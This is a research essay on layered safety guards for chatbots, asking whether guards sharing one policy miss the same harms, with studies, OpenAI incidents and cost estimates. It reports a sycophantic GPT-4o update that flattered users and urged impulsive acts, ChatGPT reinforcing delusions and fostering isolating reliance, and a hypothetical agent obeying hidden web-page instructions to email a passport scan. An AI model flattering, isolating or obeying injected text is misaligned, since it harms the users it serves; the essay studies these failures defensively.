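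The result would depend largely on where the test cases come from. Cases drawn from the first policy's categories would favour the stacks that share that policy, as matching tests do. Cases drawn from both policies would favour the stacks with two policies, because at least one of their policies would cover every case. The cases should therefore come from people who have seen neither policy and who judge whether someone was harmed, not whether a rule was broken. The policy writers would finish before those people began collecting cases. Daniel's conversations could then be included even if neither writer had thought of a chatbot that isolates its user.

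Several other controls would matter:

- Each stack should have the same false alarm rate, because a layer with a longer policy may catch more harm simply by flagging more conversations.
- Each test should also run the same model and policy twice, to show how much two layers differ by chance, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did with repeated runs on an unprotected model.
- The researchers should use several models and several policy authors. Otherwise one unusually good model, like gpt-oss-20b on reasoning loops, could decide the result.
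- They should report the joint miss rate separately for harms that both policies name, that only one names and that neither names.

The last of these would test the central claim directly. If different models with the same policy catch unlisted harms almost as often as layers with different policies, then sharing a policy matters much less than the mathematics suggests.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends comparing judges that share a pretrained model but differ in later training, judges from separate pretraining runs, and judges from different providers. It also recommends measuring how much their errors overlap instead of assuming it from the category. These comparisons vary only the model, and adding a second policy to each would also measure the effect of changing the instructions. That would take little extra work with guards that take the policy as input, and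 most of the work would be collecting and judging harms that neither policy's author chose.

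## What happens when a harm is missing from every layer's list?

Nobody has run that two-by-two experiment, but two other kinds of evidence bear on the same question. Researchers have tested guard models on harms missing from the guards' own taxonomies. OpenAI has also published accounts of harms that got past ChatGPT's safeguards, in enough detail to ask whether a missing category was to blame.

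### Bloomberg's financial rules

A customer might ask a brokerage's chatbot, "Should I buy SPY today?", referring to a fund that tracks the US stock market. If the chatbot says yes, it may have given investment advice that the firm doesn't offer, but a general-purpose guard model isn't designed to flag that. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025), Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg measured how often guards miss cases like this.

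They first wrote a taxonomy of fourteen categories, based on financial rules and the risks that financial firms face. "Impartiality" covers recommending trades or brokers and forecasting prices. "Misconduct" covers inside information, market manipulation and bribery. "Social media headline risk" covers the subjects that general guards already list, such as violence, hate, illegal weapons and self-harm.

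The test cases came from four events at which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled each query by majority vote. They labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 queries as violations of the taxonomy. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no guard should flag.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested four guards on the queries: Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. They ran each guard once with its developer's default list and once with an expanded prompt that described financial categories missing from that list. The expanded prompts still left out discrimination, irrelevance and prompt injection (text written to override a system's instructions).

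The table shows the percentage of violating queries that each guard flagged, first with the default list and then with the expanded prompt. Any flag counts, even one with the wrong category.

| Category | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 1 → 1 | 32 → 35 | 5 → 16 | 0 → 73 |
| Misconduct | 23 → 19 | 37 → 43 | 43 → 56 | 16 → 55 |
| Confidential disclosure | 1 → 2 | 14 → 15 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 24 |
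| Personal information | 1 → 0 | 41 → 38 | 6 → 7 | 0 → 41 |
| Counterfactual narrative | 4 → 1 | 16 → 18 | 13 → 21 | 5 → 26 |
| Defamation | 2 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 12 → 20 | 10 → 15 |
| Discrimination (10 cases) | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Offensive language (46 cases) | 20 → 0 | 15 → 15 | 43 → 52 | 30 → 50 |
| Irrelevance | 6 → 0 | 11 → 9 | 13 → 16 | 7 → 7 |
| Prompt injection | 4 → 1 | 17 → 18 | 12 → 17 | 4 → 20 |
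| Social media headline risk | 23 → 1 | 26 → 25 | 46 → 49 | 40 → 42 |
| *Ordinary queries wrongly flagged* | 0 → 0 | 0.2 → 5.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0 → 32.8 |

Breaches of impartiality show the effect of a missing category most clearly. Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialised advice, including financial advice, and flagged 32% of these breaches with its default list. The other three guards have no such category and flagged between 0% and 5%.

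Stacking all four guards would have helped very little. Even if no two guards ever flagged the same query, at least 62% of the impartiality breaches and at least 80% of the confidential disclosure breaches would have passed every layer. Correlation between the guards explains little of this, because three of the four missed nearly every impartiality breach. If their errors had been fully independent, 64% of those breaches would still have got through.

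### Adding the missing categories to the prompt

A company can describe the new categories in the prompt of a policy-conditioned guard, but Gehrmann and colleagues were surprised by how little this achieved. ShieldGemma went from 0% to 73% on impartiality, but it also began to flag almost a third of ordinary business queries. If one query in 10,000 were malicious, a rate Gehrmann and colleagues use as an illustration, ShieldGemma would block about 3,300 harmless queries for every malicious one that arrived.

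With the longer prompt, Llama Guard 3 produced many more false alarms and caught almost nothing extra. The original Llama Guard flagged 1% of headline-risk queries, down from 23%, although its developers had trained it on these harms. AEGIS caught 56% of misconduct, up from 43%, and its false alarms barely rose.

Gehrmann and colleagues suggest that a new description in the prompt can't overcome the guards' fine-tuning to recognise particular taxonomies, but the study has no comparison that would test this hypothesis. Giving the same expanded prompt to a general-purpose model that wasn't trained as a guard would have shown whether fine-tuning was the obstacle, or whether the cause was instead poor category descriptions or hard queries.

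Missing categories also can't explain the whole shortfall, because the guards did badly even on subjects they were built to cover. Their developers report F1 scores, which combine misses with false alarms, of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3, 0.83 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for AEGIS. On headline risk, the same guards scored 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 when only flags with the right category counted. Gehrmann and colleagues concede that definitions vary but think this explains only a small part of the drop. Definitions may matter more for defamation, which is on Llama Guard 3's list, yet the guard caught 5% of cases. Bloomberg's definition includes speculative and unverified claims, about organisations as well as people, so the two definitions may overlap very little.

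Many of Bloomberg's violations would not count as harms in other settings. "My tooth hurts, what should I do?" violates its taxonomy because a financial tool should keep to finance. None of the eight setups flagged "but Indian Govt is corrupt right?", and many people would say they were right not to. The study is therefore good evidence about what happens when a firm with special rules buys general guards, but weaker evidence about harms that any outsider would recognise, like the one in Daniel's conversations.

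### Newer guards and more kinds of harm

Nobody appears to have published a test of newer guards on Bloomberg's queries. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026), by other researchers, tests language models on financial misconduct with its own set of 989 prompts.

The nearest substitute is *POLY-GUARD* (unrelated to PolyGuard, the multilingual guard), a benchmark that covers eight subjects, including finance. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 real policies, including platform rules, legal codes and guidance from financial regulators. They had AI models with few safety restrictions write examples that broke each rule, then produced harmless versions on the same topics. They tested 19 guards on both sets.

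On the finance examples, guards caught between 0% of harmful cases (Microsoft's Azure Content Safety) and 86% (the smaller of two Granite Guardian models from IBM). Llama Guard 4 caught 61%, up from 49% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. But Llama Guard 4's F1 score of 0.585 implies that it also flagged roughly half of the harmless examples, since the benchmark has about as many of those as harmful ones. The smaller Granite Guardian model's F1 was 0.90, which implies that it flagged few harmless examples.

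A financial firm could therefore gain a lot by choosing a different guard. But these examples mostly concern fraud, insider trading, money laundering and disinformation, which a guard with a general category for crime has some chance of catching. The 86% doesn't show that Granite Guardian would stop a chatbot from recommending a fund.

Performance also varied widely within a single subject. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the average F1 across all the guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Kang and colleagues conclude that developers have neglected some risks. That is plausible, since every taxonomy compared earlier has a category for hate, but they didn't check which guards' lists covered identity misrepresentation. Identity misrepresentation may instead be harder to detect, because a false identity can look normal in the text. The averages also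 don't show whether all the guards missed the same examples.

The same Instagram test provides some evidence that a model's category list isn't a hard limit on what it can detect. Llama Guard's average F1 rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. On misinformation it rose from 0.045 to 0.692, even though Llama Guard 4 has no general misinformation category, only narrower ones for elections and defamation. Better models or broader training data evidently helped it detect some harms outside its list. Its F1 on hate speech fell slightly with the last version, from 0.777 to 0.734.

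### Image guards with a closed list

Research on image guards provides the comparison missing from the Bloomberg study. Piao and colleagues tested guards under five AI-written safety policies of varying strictness that the guards had not seen in training. One policy permits everything in the test, while another forbids pictures of people kissing. The images came from the test set of LlavaGuard, a guard with nine categories of harmful image.

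QwenGuard, a guard from LlavaGuard's developers, scored 84.6 out of 100 on the developers' own benchmark but averaged 32.8 under the five new policies. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of similar size, scored 57.1 on the benchmark and averaged 48.7 under the new policies. The specialised guard did better under the familiar policy and worse under unfamiliar ones, as the Bloomberg hypothesis would predict. In one example, the policy explicitly allowed historical and educational displays of guns, but QwenGuard still marked an old revolver in a museum case as unsafe.

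The training method seems to be part of the cause. Piao and colleagues trained a guard on the same data as QwenGuard but used reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct verdict under the policy it was given. Their guard scored 45.6 under the new policies, far above QwenGuard but slightly below the general model.

Piao and colleagues also state that LlavaGuard can't recognise harmful categories outside its nine. A user can switch a category off or adjust the rules within it, but can't add a tenth. Their experiment doesn't directly test this claim about LlavaGuard's design, because all the test images fall within the nine categories and only the rules about them change. The test is also small, with 62 pairs of images, but it does show that a guard can have trouble following new instructions even about subjects it was trained on.

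### Three reasons a deployed system fails

All these tests measured guards separately, against lists that researchers had chosen. To learn whether shared lists cause failures in real products, one has to look at particular failures and ask what each layer was supposed to catch. There are three possibilities:

- **Unnamed harm:** no layer's policy covered it.
- **Named harm, badly detected:** a policy covered it, but the layers failed to recognise it.
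- **Permitted harm:** the developer knew about it and decided to let it through.

Only an unnamed harm supports the argument about shared gaps.

OpenAI has described several of ChatGPT's failures. Sorting them means checking more than one list, because OpenAI records its standards in several places. The Model Spec is its public document on how its models should behave. It also has more detailed internal policies and a set of tests it runs on each new model before release.

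| Case | Was the harm named at the time? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update, April 2025 | In the Model Spec, but in no release test | Named and badly detected, then permitted |
| Delusions and mania, before October 2025 | Not in the baseline release tests | Closest to an unnamed harm |
| Emotional reliance, before October 2025 | Under research, but not in the baseline release tests | Known to staff, unnamed in the tests |
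| Self-harm in long or separate conversations | Yes, since early 2023 | Named and badly detected |
| Delusions alleged in the 2026 lawsuits | Depends on when the conversations took place | Impossible to sort so far |

### The agreeable update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

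OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update had passed. Automated tests measured its abilities and personality, safety tests could block the launch, experienced staff chatted with it, and a small number of users tried it. The safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, who were not involved here. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. The user trial was misleading, since people tend to like being agreed with. Some of the training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward probably weakened the main reward that had been holding sycophancy in check.

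A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched anyway. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

In this case the harm had been named, but the automated tests could not detect it, and OpenAI decided to go ahead with the launch. The case is still relevant to diversity because the testers, applying their own sense of how a good assistant behaves, caught what the formal tests had missed. Their warning alone could not stop the launch, just as a single pressure channel cannot shut down a reactor that requires a majority vote. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches when such judgements point to behavioural problems, even if user trials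 look good.

### Delusions and emotional reliance

Four months later, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the layers meant to protect people in distress. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold instructions for self-harm and steer people towards help. Classifiers blocked replies that went against this training. ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions, and human reviewers examined conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else.

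OpenAI acknowledged that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm. It gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and happily tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger, and could reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity.

OpenAI's description of the classifiers suggests why another layer might not have helped. If the classifiers looked for replies that went against the model's safety training, they applied the same standard as the model. This is the closest example in the public record to Daniel's stack, but the comparison rests on one sentence in a blog post, and the classifiers' actual policy may have been broader.

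In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. It had written detailed taxonomies of both with the help of clinicians. It also made the Model Spec more explicit about respecting users' real-world relationships and not affirming beliefs that may stem from delusion or mania.

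The taxonomy for emotional reliance describes people who become exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That would cover Daniel, whose case is missing from all four public taxonomies compared earlier. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment. With the 900 million weekly users it reported the following February, that would be more than a million people.

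OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows the effect of the new lists. OpenAI ran the new tests on the August 2025 version of its default model, which predates them. The scores are the share of test conversations in which the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow.

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
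| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Eleven harms already in the tests | 65.3% to 93.3% | 70.6% to 95.9% |

The August model did worse on both new tests than on any of the eleven old ones. After OpenAI wrote the taxonomies and trained on them, scores on the new tests rose by 47 and 65 points, while no score on the old tests changed by more than 13. Naming a harm and then training for it clearly had a large effect.

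The contrast was smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, OpenAI built each test around cases that its models were getting wrong at the time, so the two new tests targeted recent models' weak spots, while later training had a chance to fix some of the failures behind the older tests. Second, OpenAI used its own policies as the standard for both training and grading, so these are matching tests. When clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o, they counted 39% fewer undesirable replies on mental health and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. On the automated tests, failures fell by 90% or more, though from a different starting model.

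It is also unclear how far these harms were missing. OpenAI wrote in May that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made it part of the launch process. In August it reported that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy reliance and poor responses in mental health emergencies. People at the company knew about the harms and were measuring them in some form, but the baseline tests required for every new model did not include them.

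This supports only part of the shared-gap argument, the claim that a layer built to cover a list of harms does badly on harms the list omits. But OpenAI had noticed this omission, so it could add the harms to the shared standard and did not need a separately written policy to find them.

### Self-harm in long conversations

Self-harm had been on OpenAI's lists from the start, but the layers still sometimes missed it, so a policy omission doesn't explain ChatGPT's failures over suicide. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the effect of safety training could fade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

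OpenAI continued working on the second problem in 2026. In February, its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In May, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) addressed a harder version of the problem, in which warning signs appear in one conversation and a harmless-looking request comes in another. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time.

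According to OpenAI, the May updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the number of dangerous conversations that still get past the safeguards is unknown. The fix resembles functional diversity because it lets the system detect what a check on one message or one conversation can't.

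But the summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. Delusions and emotional reliance also tend to build up over weeks, so a layer that retains information from earlier conversations would be well suited to detecting them. OpenAI says it kept the scope narrow deliberately, to limit the summaries to rare and serious situations. It says it may extend the method to other areas, possibly including biology and cybersecurity.

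That makes the narrow scope deliberate, and OpenAI has made a similar choice about police referrals. In 2025 it said that human reviewers could refer imminent threats to others to law enforcement, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A second team writing its own policy might decide differently, but it would not be correcting an oversight by OpenAI.

### The lawsuits of 2026

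In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. On 14 October, eight states sued the company separately. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking, gives dangerous medical advice and has in some instances encouraged people to harm themselves or others. In response, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. No court has ruled on the allegations.

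Any of the three explanations could fit the claim about delusions. If the conversations took place before October 2025, the harm may have been missing from the release tests and perhaps from the classifiers' policy. If they took place later, delusions were on OpenAI's list and the layers failed to detect them. The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more. If that is true, the company permitted at least some of the harm.

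OpenAI's documents aren't enough to answer this question. They describe the Model Spec and the release tests fairly well, but not the policies that the company's classifiers and reviewers followed on a given date. They report how the model scored but almost nothing about whether the classifiers would have stopped the replies it got wrong, so the October figures are miss rates for only one layer. No public document gives a joint miss rate for a harm that was absent from every layer's policy.

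Public documents are also unlikely to contain many clear cases. A company can describe a harm only after somebody has noticed it, and by then the harm usually has a name and a place on some list. Harms that no layer covers and no one has yet reported would not appear in these documents, so the small number of clear cases is weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

To classify any single conversation, an investigator would need the policy each layer was following that day and the verdict it returned. OpenAI has no obvious reason to publish either, but a court can order a company to hand over such records, so the lawsuits may produce the first case that outsiders can classify with confidence.

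## How can each layer be given a different policy, and what does that cost?

OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about by adding delusions and emotional reliance to its lists. A company that wants protection against gaps it hasn't noticed needs layers that look for different things. It can have different people write the policies, or make each layer watch a different part of the same event. Guards that read their policy at run time make both options easy to try, though they don't always follow the text. A second policy also makes the stack refuse more harmless requests, so the company has to decide how many of these refusals it will accept for each additional problem it catches.

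### Separate authors

Suppose the company behind Daniel's chatbot asks a psychiatric nurse, a lawyer, a security engineer and a moderator in another country to write one policy each. None of them sees the other drafts or the company's twelve categories. The nurse might write about warning signs of a crisis, such as lost sleep, skipped medication and broken contact with family. The lawyer would be more likely to think of defamation, and the engineer of stolen passwords. The moderator might add a local kind of fraud the other three had never heard of. The company then gives each policy to a different layer.

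Salako and Strigini's proof that separate influences don't raise the expected joint failure rate applies to versions produced by matched processes, such as policies written by two lawyers at the same firm. Policies written by people from different professions are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case of different methods, in which one team's hard cases can be easy for the other, so their gaps should overlap less than those in policies by two similar writers. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a safeguard stack.

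The nearest substitute is the set of 28 image policies that Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built in *PolicyShiftGuard* for settings such as social media, family protection, medical education and journalism. One policy permits nudity in medical images, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. But the same team wrote all 28, and each covers one of seven risk categories. The policies differ in what they allow within a category, so an image that is harmful for a reason outside those categories would pass them all.

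Policies by different writers can also have the same gap if the writers follow the same brief. For *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), AI models from three companies wrote 3,000 policies for testing guards, partly to limit the influence of any single model. All the policies cover the same ten subjects, which the researchers adapted from AILuminate. A shared list suits a test, but a company that gave its nurse and its lawyer the same ten headings would get two policies limited to the same subjects.

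A better brief would ask each writer what events in these conversations they would want to know about, without giving them a list. A coordinator can answer a writer's questions but shouldn't circulate the answers, because that puts the same idea in every draft. The coordinator of the 1993 flight-control experiment circulated answers in this way.

The influence of a shared employer is harder to remove. All four writers work for a company that profits when Daniel comes back every evening, so all four may hesitate to write a rule against an overly agreeable chatbot. At least one writer should come from outside the company.

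### Source, failure and harm

Even a single author can write policies that check for different things. *AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that existing lists of agent risks mix different kinds of category. For example, they list prompt injection, which is a source of danger, alongside unauthorised access, which is a result. *AgentDoG* therefore classifies each case on three axes, which are the source of the risk, the way the agent failed, and the real-world harm.

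A company could assign each axis to a different layer. Suppose an AI travel assistant opens a hotel's web page and follows hidden text telling it to email the traveller's passport scan to a "verification desk". The table shows how three layers might judge this case and Daniel's.

| Axis | What the list contains | Travel assistant | Daniel's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Eight sources, including malicious users, hidden instructions and corrupted tool results | Hidden instructions in a web page | Only a general entry for the model's own failures |
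| Way of failing | Eleven failures, including acting without consent and misusing tools | Sending a document without confirmation | Perhaps misleading or unverified information |
| Real-world harm | Ten harms, including privacy, financial and psychological harm | Loss of privacy | Interpersonal harm, which includes damage to social relationships |

Each layer's policy gives a separate reason to stop the passport email, so the other two layers could still have caught it if the harm list had left out privacy. Daniel's case shows a different benefit. None of the four taxonomies compared earlier includes his loss, but *AgentDoG*'s list of harms does, because that list describes what happens to people rather than what a forbidden message contains.

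All three layers would also raise many unnecessary alarms. The source layer would flag a web page with hidden instructions even if the assistant ignored them. The failure list includes completing a task inefficiently, and the harm list includes poor performance, which could cover almost any mistake. A company would have to cut such entries or treat them as information for engineers.

*AgentDoG* doesn't test this arrangement. Its guard is a single model that learns all three lists, so its results show that one model can use the axes, but not that separate layers would fail on different cases. The axes also blur, since the paper's introduction treats unauthorised access as a consequence and a later section treats it as a way of behaving. One team wrote all three lists, so a danger it misunderstood could be missing from each, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about reactor channels. The source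 and failure lists still depend less on anyone having foreseen a particular harm, which brings them close to specifications with no harm list.

### Guards that read their policy

Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of examples labeled according to a policy. The classifier learns the rules only from those labels, so a new policy requires new labels and new training. Policies from four authors would require four datasets, while a policy-conditioned guard takes the policy as input and would need only the four texts.

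OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such guards, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies to the content, and returns its conclusion and reasoning. They follow the method of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI gave that model policies and content to label, and rewarded it when its judgements matched those of human experts.

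SingGuard, the Ant Group guard, is trained to check its rules one at a time and mark each as a hit, not a hit or not applicable. It returns "unsafe" with the title of the first rule the content breaks, and "safe" only after checking all of them. This takes about seven seconds per item. A fast mode skips the reasoning and takes less than half a second, and a hybrid mode reasons only when the first verdict is uncertain.

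The developers knew that a guard can learn a shortcut from familiar content to a familiar label and then ignore whatever policy is in front of it. *SingGuard* describes how they varied the active policy during training to prevent this:

- They showed the guard the same content under the full policy, part of it, a single relevant or irrelevant rule, or several rules merged and reworded.
- They edited rules by widening a ban, adding an exemption or requiring evidence of intent, and worked out the correct label again each time. The same text could become a violation or stop being one.
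- They had another model write rules from outside the default taxonomy, such as a ban on certain conduct in sport, and had further models check that each rule was general and fitted the example.

A later stage of training rewards the guard for its final answer but does not adjust its opening word, "safe" or "unsafe". This was meant to keep the reasoning from merely justifying a hasty first verdict.

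SingGuard enforces new prohibitions better than a general model does, but far from reliably. *SingGuard* reports a test of 2,000 examples, a quarter of which were harmless under the default rules but forbidden by a new one. SingGuard's slow mode judged 57% of these correctly, compared with 38% for a general model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When the new rules permitted something that the defaults banned, SingGuard was right 72% of the time and the general model 74%. The 57% matters most for a second layer, because its policy is meant to catch what the first one permits.

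### Does a new policy change the verdict?

Other researchers have compared guards on familiar and unfamiliar policies. Song and colleagues held back 12 of their 28 policies when they trained their own guard. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard for agents on policies of up to 100 rules, and tests it on the paper's own data and on DynaBench, another team's benchmark of user-written rules. In *UNIGUARD* (2026), Pham, Vu and colleagues ran PolicyGuard-4B, a guard built to detect policy violations, on records of AI agents at work. Piao and colleagues also trained guards on one of their five image policies and tested them on all five. *PolicyMem* (2026) presents a system that stores policies from several taxonomies. It takes versions that learned from four taxonomies and tests them on a fifth.

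| Guard | Measure | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard by Song and colleagues (7 billion parameters) | F1 | 86.8 | 67.0 on held-back policies |
| *AdaGuard* (4 billion parameters) | Accuracy | 89.3% | 71.8% on DynaBench |
| PolicyGuard-4B, tested by Pham and colleagues | F1 | 87.6 | 7.1 on agent records |
| Guard trained on the strictest policy by Piao and colleagues | F1 | 84.4 | 19.2 on the second most permissive policy |
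| *PolicyMem* | AUROC | 0.958 | 0.930 on an unseen taxonomy |

The two largest drops are less informative than they look. PolicyGuard-4B faced a new format as well as new rules, and Pham and colleagues' study is mainly about formats. The guard trained on the strictest image policy scored 19.2 on the permissive one, which allows sexually suggestive images but forbids desecrating national symbols. The general model it started from scored 20.6, so training had lowered the score only slightly. Training did the clearest damage to a guard trained only on the policy that permits everything. It learned to answer "safe" every time and scored zero on the other four policies.

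Song and colleagues also measured whether a guard correctly changes its verdict on the same image when the policy changes. Six existing specialised guards, including Llama Guard 4, scored between 1.6 and 10.5 out of 100. Their own guard scored 73.8 on familiar policies and 70.4 on held-back ones, so this kind of training can teach a guard to respond to the policy text. But on the held-back policies, the general model Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 74.2, higher than their guard's 67.0. A company might do better giving its second policy to a strong general model than to a small specialised guard, if it can accept the cost and delay.

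*PolicyMem* provides the best evidence that transfer can work. The guard's AUROC (the chance that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one) barely fell on a new taxonomy, because the unsafe cases there still resembled the policies stored from the other four taxonomies. This is reassuring for anyone deploying the guard under a new policy, but it also suggests that published taxonomies overlap heavily.

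### A guard that keeps its old habits

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, directly tested whether guards use their rules. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed for user-written policies, changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Yet all three setups mostly answered "safe" when the whole policy was deleted. DynaGuard's verdicts evidently depended on whether it had a policy, but often not on which rules the policy contained.

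Shuffling the rules, which doesn't change their meaning, also cut DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to its specialised training. That is plausible, but they compared DynaGuard with a smaller general model rather than the model it was built from.

A guard like this undermines specification diversity without anyone noticing. Two copies of DynaGuard with different rules would give the same verdict more often than their rules call for, and if a company deleted a ban from one layer, that layer would still enforce it. The expanded financial prompts at Bloomberg may have achieved so little for a similar reason. A company can detect the problem by running Li and colleagues' test on its own guard and policy, deleting a rule and checking whether the verdicts change.

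Models also make more mistakes when policies are complicated. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. Their simplest policies had about 16 independent rules, and the next level had about 29, including exceptions and conditions. The hardest level had rules of this kind written in an invented vocabulary. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right rules in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases on the three levels. GPT-5.5, the general model with the best average on a more lenient score, did so in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9%. Accuracy was also low when OpenAI tested models on several policies at once. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got every policy right for 46.3% of inputs, slightly more than the much bigger GPT-5 at 43.2%.

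These scores exaggerate the problem for a layer that only needs to block. Zhang and colleagues' conversations broke about six rules each, so a guard that found five of the six scored zero, even though finding one would have been enough to stop the conversation. But errors with exceptions matter in practice, because a policy grants permission through its exceptions. Models often applied an exception because a phrase resembled it, without checking the rest of the conversation.

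When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-safeguard-120b about each rule separately, with the relevant exceptions attached, its scores rose sharply, to 46.5%, 42.3% and 8.0%. A second policy should therefore be a short list of rules that stand alone, and the guard should answer a separate question about each. That takes more computing time, and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions belong to which rule.

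### What the extra refusals buy

In the earlier example with a 5% gap, changing the second layer's policy cut the joint miss rate from 5.95% to 3.52%. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Two layers that share a policy would miss about 60 of the harmful requests, while two layers with different policies would miss about 35.

Suppose also that each layer wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Two layers that share a policy will often flag the same ones, since they apply the same vague or overly broad rule. If 0.8% of harmless requests trigger both layers, the stack wrongly flags 1.2% in total. Layers with different policies share fewer false alarms, so if only 0.2% trigger both, the total is 1.8%. A shared policy therefore reduces total false alarms, even though it makes the layers more likely to miss the same harmful requests.

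The increase from 1.2% to 1.8% means flagging about 6,000 more harmless requests to catch 24 more harmful ones, or about 250 for each. The stack with the shared policy flags only about 13 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches.

These figures are invented, and the ratio is sensitive to them. If only 100 requests in the million were harmful, the second policy would catch two or three more, with about 2,500 false alarms for each. The estimate also assumes that the second layer applies its new policy as well as the first layer applies the old one. If the second layer missed 43% of the harms that only its own policy covers, as SingGuard did with newly banned content, the joint miss rate would be 4.51%, and the second policy would catch about 14 more harms, with more than 400 false alarms for each.

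Whether 250 refusals are worth one catch depends on the harm prevented. If each refusal wastes a minute, one extra catch uses about four hours of other people's time. That is easy to justify for blocking instructions for a nerve agent or a suicide, where the harm is irreversible, but hard to justify for stopping someone from copying song lyrics. Some refusals do serious damage, such as refusing to tell a parent what dose of a drug is dangerous when a child has just swallowed some. A company can limit the damage and lost time by using its second policy only for severe, irreversible harms, and by leaving out subjects where a refusal could be dangerous.

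Safety reasoning also takes computing power, which OpenAI says has reached as much as 16% of the total in some of its recent launches. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a second layer that uses gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a different policy may be weaker than the first.

Each policy also needs its own tests. Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy without changing its meaning, then repeated the experiment with a second policy. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts were the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy and the most sensitive under the second. A company choosing a guard can't assume that its results on one policy will hold for another.

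### Reviewing requests that one layer flags

The company doesn't have to refuse every flagged request. It could refuse immediately when both layers object and send the request to a reviewer when only one does. With different policies, and the same figures as before, this is what happens to the million requests:

| | Both layers flag | One layer flags | Neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful requests | 745 refused | 220 reviewed | 35 missed |
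| 999,000 harmless requests | 2,000 refused | 16,000 reviewed | 981,000 answered |

Immediate refusals of harmless requests fall from about 18,000 to 2,000, well below the 12,000 under the shared policy. The reviewer gets about 16,200 requests, of which one in 74 is harmful. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 270 hours, so a large company would probably use a slower and more capable model for most of the reviews.

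If reviewers mistakenly clear 10% of the harmful requests they see, 22 more get through and the total rises from 35 to 57, almost as many as under the shared policy. The main benefit over that policy is then fewer refusals.

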